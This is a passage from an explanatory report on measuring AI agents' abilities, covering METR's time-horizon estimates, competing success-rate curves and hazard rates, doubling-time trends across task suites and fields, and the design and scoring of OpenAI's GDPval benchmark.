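For 80%, this is −0.223 divided by −0.693, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For 99%, it is −0.01005 divided by −0.693, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's 2025 results roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the model's predicted ratio of 0.32, given how noisy the data were, but had not run a formal statistical test.

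The model fits Opus 4.6 much less well. Given that system's 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes.

### Errors per step

One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a long series of steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use this idea, which they credit to Sinha and colleagues, to show how an agent's error rate determines its horizon.

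Suppose each step has a chance ε of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the required success rate, *q*, and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when ε is small. Since ε is in the denominator, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps, and cutting the error rate to 0.5% gives it the same chance of getting through 138. If each step takes a person a minute, the agent's 50% horizon grows from 1 hour 9 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes.

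Raising the success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 80% and 99% horizons too. A small improvement per step can therefore greatly lengthen the jobs an agent can do.

This calculation leaves out the fact that agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that repaired half its errors would do as well as one that made half as many and repaired none. Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

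### Why 99% horizons depend on the curve

METR's logistic curve and the half-life model give very different horizons at high success rates. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the figures for Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds under the logistic curve and about ten minutes under the half-life model.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third option, the Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the hazard rate change:

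P = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter *s* sets the length scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. METR later fitted a Weibull curve to Opus 4.6, and its 50% and 80% horizons imply a *k* of about 0.5.

The table compares the three curves. The half-life and logistic columns start from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the Weibull column uses METR's fit.

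| Success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 11 h 10 min |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 8 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 18 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 20 sec | 8 sec |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree at 50% and 80%, where METR has plenty of evidence, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.5. Ord later cited a case with a much larger gap, in which the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's.

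Researchers can't tell from METR's results which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted seven others better. To tell the curves apart, researchers would need to measure how often agents fail at very easy tasks, which Hamilton estimated could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A 99% horizon of 20 seconds also falls in the gap between METR's very short tasks and its longer ones.

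The choice of curve also changes the estimate of how long high reliability would take. Suppose all horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did. With the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, the delay would be more than six years.

### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

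Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Taken literally, this means an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no clear relationship with capability. Hamilton cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the data were limited and errors in the two parameters tend to be correlated.

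Ord was persuaded, and dropped the constant hazard rate in February 2026. The main reason, given in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was that *k* came out below 1 for every model. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as the half-life model because it has an extra parameter, but that wouldn't explain this consistency. If *k* is below 1, agents should do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve to the logistic one but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

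Another explanation for the low values of *k*, which Ord raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and the suite has equal numbers of each. The agent would complete 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 55%. On two-hour tasks the figures would be 71% and 6%, an average of 38%. A single half-life that gave 55% at one hour would give only 30% at two. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant on every task.

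Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem affects METR's data generally. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. A horizon curve, however precisely researchers measure it, therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

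Zhao showed that repeated runs can help reveal whether the hazard rate stays constant, rises or falls during a task. If it is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour version of it, so an agent with a four-hour horizon should succeed in both of two runs on half of all two-hour tasks. If the hazard rate rises, the last two hours of a four-hour task are riskier than a fresh two-hour run, so the agent should reach the same 50% rate on tasks somewhat longer than two hours. If it falls, the agent should reach that rate only on shorter tasks.

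Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In Zhao's analysis of the newer suite, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about four hours and an estimated 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row on tasks of nearly three hours, which suggests a rising hazard rate. The five strongest models in METR's first suite all showed the same pattern, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared technical problems.

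The evidence that hazard rates rise is weaker than the evidence that the curves can't settle the question. In the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have rising hazard rates, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

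Even if these assumptions hold, a rising hazard rate could have two causes. Errors might build up as an agent works, or longer tasks might be harder for AI than their extra length suggests. We can't tell which from METR's data because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until someone does this, a manager can't infer from a horizon curve that an agent is safer to leave alone after an hour of good work.

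### Is 50% too low?

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were reading too much into the results METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He called 50% success a low and arbitrary bar. He thinks generative AI's main problem is unreliability, which a graph based on 50% success doesn't address. Some commentators worried that Mythos had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure, but Marcus pointed out that the suite still had plenty of room to measure it at 80% success, and more at 95%.

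Marcus is right that a long 50% horizon doesn't make an agent reliable. But an unreliable agent can still save time if its work is easy to check. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a person four hours, and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If the person does the whole job whenever the agent fails, they spend two and a half hours on average. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to four and the agent saves no time. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay made a similar point, that a 50% success rate is very useful when someone reviews the work but disastrous when it goes straight to a customer.

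Longer horizons may also save less time than they seem to. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa wrote that doubling an agent's horizon doesn't double how much work it automates. Even if the agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, while METR's whole suite has 228. The number has to be large because failures would be rare. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so a much smaller set could easily show no failures.

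Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. The same broken tasks would hardly affect a 50% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That expectation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. If the slope of that curve stays about the same from one model to the next, all the horizons will appear to grow together, whether or not rare failures on easy tasks become less common.

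### How often people succeed

People also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's data on its contractors to argue that AI shouldn't be held to the same success rate at every task length. On METR's fitted curve, people succeed at 50% of tasks that take 98 minutes and 22% of those that take 16 hours. Extending the curve to a month gives about 3%. An AI that completed half of all month-long tasks would then be far more reliable than the people METR tested, so a 50% success rate would be the wrong threshold for human-level performance.

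The same curve gives people an 80% horizon of about eight minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two seconds. Software engineers can clearly do some longer tasks reliably, so a flat curve can give absurd results at 99%, for people as well as for AI.

The human curve falls partly because many contractors gave up early. The 3% figure also depends on extending the curve far beyond any task that METR tested, and on counting a month as about 720 hours. METR usually defines a month as 167 working hours, which would make the figure about 7%.

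People's success seems to fall more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer. Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's contractors succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, when a half-life of an hour and a half would imply about 0.4%. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.37 for people, well below that of any leading model. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that combining the results of strong and weak workers would also flatten the curve, even if each worker had a constant hazard rate.

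The LessWrong post proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than people, the point where their success curves cross. For GPT-5 this was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon at the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 444 billion minutes, because its curve was almost parallel to the human one. If people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the figure for Opus 4.5 would have been 36 minutes.

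METR's current baselines are too weak for a measure this sensitive. Even with better baselines, a comparison with people wouldn't replace a fixed standard everywhere, because some jobs, according to the post, require a certain success rate regardless of how often people achieve it.

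## How horizons have grown, and how they differ between fields

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. Among models released from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Among newer models alone, the estimated doubling time is roughly three to five and a half months. Horizons in other fields have grown similarly, but their lengths differ enormously. In mid-2025, models that could do an hour or more of programming could manage only a minute or two of work that involved clicking through web pages.

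### Fitting the trend

The trend line uses only models that set a record when they came out, which were 17 of the 33 in METR's first set of results. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + bd

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date in days, and *b* is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/*b* days, so a *b* of 0.005 means one doubling every 200 days.

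In METR's fit to the record-setting models up to March 2025, the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Comparing just two models gives nearly the same rate. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 56 minutes in February 2025. That is a 1,680-fold increase, or 10.7 doublings in about 2,200 days, which works out to one every 205 days.

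An error that affects every model equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length changes the line's slope. If the recorded time rose by a factor of 2.2 whenever the true time doubled, horizons that seemed to double every 207 days would actually double every 235 days.

An error in one model's horizon changes the estimated doubling time more when the models being compared were released closer together. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were twice as long as measured, the doubling time estimated from two models six years apart would fall from 205 days to 188. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the measured horizon doubled every 115 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were twice as long as measured, that figure would fall to 81 days. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor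 of two in each direction, so errors this large are to be expected.

METR found that an exponential fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

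The line covers the public models that METR has had time to test, which aren't always the strongest available. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### From two seconds to 16 hours

The table covers the best models from 2019 to spring 2026. The intervals up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's first suite, and the last two rows use Time Horizon 1.1. The rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from Lee. The 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that relayed METR's results. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam.

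| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 sec | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 sec | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 2.5 to 10 min | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 15 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 25 min |
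| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | – | About 4 h |

The 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow together in the short run. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but a few failures on easy tasks would also have held the 80% horizon down by flattening the curve.

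Over a longer period the 80% horizon has kept up, rising from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for Mythos Preview, or four doublings in a little over a year. Part of this rise came from METR's new task suite and from its March 2026 correction, which generally raised 80% horizons.

### How fast horizons double

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the years and suite it uses. The last column shows each doubling time as growth per year.

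| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | First | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | First | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | First | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | First | 109 days | – | 10 times |
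| 2024 to November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for later starting years. Steady exponential growth would give about the same doubling time from any starting year, so the table suggests that growth sped up around 2023 or 2024.

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their old results with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if growth had been slower before 2023 and faster since.

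There is much less evidence for the 89-day doubling time than for the seven-month one. METR had retested only 14 models, 11 of them record-setters, and fewer still date from 2024 or later. It gives no uncertainty interval for either estimate that starts in 2024. These figures predate the March 2026 correction, but even cutting the newest horizons by 20%, about a third of a doubling, would lengthen the 89 days by only a few days.

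The fall from 165 days with the first suite to 131 with the new one is more than one would expect from chance alone, because the two suites share about 155 tasks. The new figure is just inside the first suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. METR's explanation, that the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, fits the change better than chance does.

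*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated that time horizons doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. It attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. Developers had been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to this. Because that share can't grow forever, the post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of the total.

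### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

The faster estimates depend most on the newest models, which METR's suites measure worst because these models fail so few of the tasks. If an agent passes seven of ten 20-hour tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With a slope of 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6, that range implies a horizon of anywhere from seven hours to about 1,500 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range, but the narrowing depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

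Opus 4.6 had this problem in February 2026. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had held the record for two months. But the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at METR's 131-day rate. Lee quotes David Rein as writing at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author had expected horizons of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, also does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

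Even before the suite ran out, it had few tasks in the range that held most of 2025's record horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the first suite. Those 14 matter most for where the fitted curve crosses 50%, but all 170 tasks in the suite help to fit it, so The Decoder was wrong to say that the whole test "only covers 14 samples".

METR reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. It added the model on May 8, 2026, along with its warning about measurements above that length. A saturated suite can still give a lower limit, since a weaker model would have failed more tasks, but not the useful upper limit a developer needs to show that a model is not yet capable of something dangerous.

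Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's pay rates give a similar total. If half of all attempts failed, as they did on METR's longer tasks, and took as long as the successes, the work would take 6,400 hours, about two and a half times as long as all the baselines for METR's first suite. Wages at $100 an hour would come to $640,000, and bonuses for succeeding and for being fastest would add another $320,000, for a total of $960,000.

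### METR's November 2026 update

METR released a new suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. It covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research.

The lengths of the suite's new, much longer tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Estimating avoids much of the cost of human baselines, but it brings in the errors METR found in its earlier estimates, which tended to be too high for the longest tasks. If TH2's longest tasks took half as long as METR estimated, the newest models' horizons could be overstated by about one doubling, which would make the models appear 3.6 months ahead of where they are.

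The new doubling time is about 110 days, almost the same as the first suite's 109 days for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. This does not support the idea that the fast growth came only from saturation, since longer tasks should then have revealed a much slower trend. It also does not show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected, although that forecast gave the slowdown until 2027 to appear.

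METR's original plot, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling every seven months, not every four as Newsroom America says. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. A reader who took four months as the starting point would see hardly any acceleration in the new figure.

METR now summarizes AI ability with a capability index, called MCI, as well as with time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues add the index and an appendix of diagnostics for the horizons. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Such a plot could show whether difficulty for AI levels off again on very long tasks.

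The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Its exponential trend applies to work that a program can check, and models remained weaker on METR's tasks that require judgment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the study of open-ended AI research, welcomed the move toward more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

### Inferring horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index

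METR can't test every model, so forecasters often estimate a model's missing horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. They mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results from many benchmarks into one number. The ECI's method resembles BRIDGE, but it estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model gets a high score if it does well on benchmarks that other models find hard. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

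Naam describes how people convert the index into horizons. Among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. If *E* is a model's score on the index, then

h₂ = h₁ × 2^((E₂ − E₁) / 5)

If the horizon doubles with every five points, a model that scores 15 points more than one with a four-hour horizon should have a horizon of 32 hours. If a doubling took four points, the estimate would be 54 hours, and if it took six, 23 hours.

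Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used this approach to estimate that the most powerful models available in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He started from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so the estimate depends on a relationship found among weaker models continuing beyond the range that suite covers. The estimate also does not cover work unlike METR's tasks.

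Anthropic's index, the AECI, suggests that progress there has sped up. METR's investigation of the company found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If five points still corresponded to one doubling, a doubling time of six months would have fallen to a little over three.

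People disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to the use of AI in research. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be true, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing the compute for its main training runs faster. But the economists' analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

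The ECI and METR's horizons may not be independent signs that AI sped up in 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that their agreement may come from a shared flaw. Developers see which benchmarks people care about and improve their models accordingly, so scores on many tests can rise together without an equal rise in ability elsewhere. The essay also argues that the units of an index like the ECI depend on modelling assumptions, so a five-point gain near the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as one near the top.

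The same essay notes that METR's horizons are roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on the suite. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon. The growth is real, since models with higher scores do complete longer tasks. But the exponential growth is in task length, and a model's underlying ability could be improving at a constant rate.

### Other kinds of work

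In July 2025, METR studied nine other benchmarks to test whether its trend was specific to its own tasks (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*). Many of these benchmarks had only approximate human completion times, so the individual results are rough. On science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Results on METR's own tasks fell well within these ranges.

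Models were far worse at using a computer as a person does, through the screen and mouse. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of this skill, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, that gap is equivalent to about two years of progress. Progress was much slower in self-driving, where METR found that the distance Tesla's cars drove between human interventions doubled only about once every 20 months.

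On some benchmarks, task length hardly predicted difficulty. Long problems were much harder for the models than short ones in competitive programming and contest mathematics, but only slightly harder in GPQA (science questions) and Video-MME (questions about videos). A question about an hour-long film may depend on one short scene, and a science question that takes an expert a long time may be easy for a model that has learned the relevant fact.

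The time horizon means little when success barely depends on task length, though the formula still produces a number. Suppose the slope β is 0.1 and a model answers 60% of ten-minute questions correctly. Its 50% horizon would be about ten hours, but if it answered 70% correctly, the horizon would be about 800 hours. The success rate is more informative in such cases, and METR concluded that time horizons may not suit video questions at all.

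METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An employer therefore can't assume that a horizon measured on software tasks applies to bookkeeping or driving. The evidence for similar growth rates is also narrow, because most of the benchmarks consist of clear-cut problems whose answers a program can mark, and developers can train models most easily on such problems.

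Even closely related tests can give different horizon lengths. In early 2026, horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's. WeirdML horizons doubled about every five months.

### SWE-bench Verified

In its original paper, METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the figure for recent models on its own suite. Both tests consist largely of programming, so one would expect the two figures to be closer.

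The annotators' human times could explain the difference, since they were far below the contractors' times for short tasks but close to them for long ones. For example, suppose an early model has a true horizon of 32 minutes and a later one has a true horizon of two hours. If the annotators' times are one-eighth of the true times for short tasks but correct for long ones, the early model's horizon will appear to be four minutes. Horizons will then appear to have doubled almost five times instead of about twice.

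In this example, a measured doubling time of 70 days would correspond to a true one of about 180 days. That would more than explain the difference from METR's suite, though the example is extreme and METR checked only six tasks. The SWE-bench Verified trend is evidence that horizons were rising quickly, but poor evidence that they were doubling every 70 days.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in late 2025 that the length of hacking and other cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. This is close to METR's long-run rate but slower than the rate METR estimates for models since 2023.

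The difference doesn't show that AI was improving more slowly at cybersecurity than at programming, because the institute used its own tasks and human completion times. METR's suite also mixes cybersecurity with other work, so progress in hacking alone could be slower or faster than its overall trend. The institute's estimate predates Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026, whose horizons rose fastest on METR's tests.

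### Ordinary office work

If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, AI goes from failing almost every task of a given length to completing almost all of them within a few years as the horizon rises. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's results as evidence of such surges. For success on a task to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds must grow 81-fold, so under METR's formula the horizon must grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), where β is the slope. With a slope of 1, that takes 6.3 doublings, or just under two years at METR's latest rate. With a slope of 0.6, it takes more than three years, and with a slope of 0.2, almost ten.

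Matthias Mertens and colleagues found much less evidence of surges in AI performance on ordinary job tasks. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and had people who do those jobs judge the AI's work, in more than 17,000 evaluations. Success rates rose gradually across tasks of all lengths. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models succeeded about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

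A 50% success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours means a time horizon of three to four hours in mid-2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, had a horizon of six to nine minutes on METR's first suite, about 30 times shorter. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. A report can take a person hours to write even if no part of it is difficult, and a language model can produce the text in a minute. METR's longer tasks more often require the agent to run something, find that it doesn't work and try again.

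The standards for success also differ. Mertens and colleagues counted work as successful if it was minimally sufficient, and success rates were lower when they asked for better quality. Their results are compatible with METR's, because software may have a steep success curve while office work has a flat one. But they undermine the idea that a rising horizon in software means other occupations will suddenly become automatable one after another. With a curve as flat as theirs, a change of a few percentage points in the success rate can greatly change the horizon, so the rise in success rate from 50% to 65% measures progress better than any doubling time calculated from it.

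## Comparing finished work with that of professionals

Time horizons are of little use for office work, but researchers can instead have judges compare an AI's work with a professional's on the same job. Two tests published in autumn 2025 did this, and their results seemed to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent matched or beat them on 2.5% of projects.

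### How GDPval works

To choose occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. GPT-4o labeled every task in the US Department of Labor's description of each occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations selected, which include compliance officer, film editor and real estate agent, together earn $3 trillion a year.

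OpenAI then recruited professionals in each occupation to write the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each expert based a task on a piece of their own work. They wrote a request, often with files to work from, and supplied the finished product to compare with the AI's. One retail executive said the tasks were like regular duties such as forecasting revenue and preparing presentations. Other experts checked that another professional could do each task with the information supplied, and every task went through at least three reviews.

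The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published comparisons use the 220 that OpenAI has made public, five for each occupation. Half of these take a professional five hours or less. The average is higher because a few take up to 100 hours. The paper gives it as 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another. Unlike METR's times, which come from timed attempts, these are the experts' own estimates, checked by reviewers.

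An expert from the same occupation grades the results by reading the request and ranking two or more pieces of work without being told who made them, a method called blind pairwise grading. One comparison usually takes more than an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score is the average of 1,980 judgments.

The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Because ties count in the AI's favor, an AI that is exactly as good as the professionals will score above 50% if there are any ties. For example, if the AI and the professionals each win 45 of 100 comparisons and the other ten are ties, the AI scores 55%.

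Experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the AI won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional won. For two experts' verdicts on the same work, H₁ and H₂, they defined

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

On average, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging over 1,980 judgments removes most of the random disagreement, but not any preference the experts share. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognizable style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

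OpenAI also used GPT-5 to build an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheap substitute but still recommends using human experts to grade.

### GDPval's results

In the first results, all judged by human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 scored about 39%. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

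Most models lost mainly because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to deliver promised files. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. Models did best on tasks of less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Scores rose quickly after that. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a walk-through of the benchmark, reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the top model in OpenAI's updated results reached roughly 74%. Human experts also judged these comparisons.

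Once models win most of their comparisons with professionals, those comparisons become less useful for ranking the models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore compares models with each other on the 220 public tasks. Its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* converts these blind comparisons into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it should lose about 56% of their comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer model may have done less work on each task. The ratings don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

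### Why a 50% rate is not half a job

Suppose a financial analyst works 40 hours a week. About 20 of those hours go into three reports like the tasks in GDPval, and the rest go to meetings, phone calls and colleagues' questions. On GDPval's public tasks, the work takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review the AI's version. If the AI's report is good enough half the time, and the analyst redoes the others from scratch, each report takes

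109 + 0.5 × 404 = 311 minutes

The analyst saves 93 minutes per report, or about 4 hours 40 minutes a week. At a 50% win-or-tie rate, the AI reduces the analyst's work by about 12%.

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula but add a few minutes for the model to run. The formula probably understates the saving, since an analyst could often repair a weak report instead of starting again, but it also assumes that the analyst always recognizes a bad one. In the interview that BusinessGhana reposted, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that people could hand some of their work to AI and do more valuable things with the time. He didn't claim that the scores meant half of these jobs could disappear.

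### How the Remote Labor Index works

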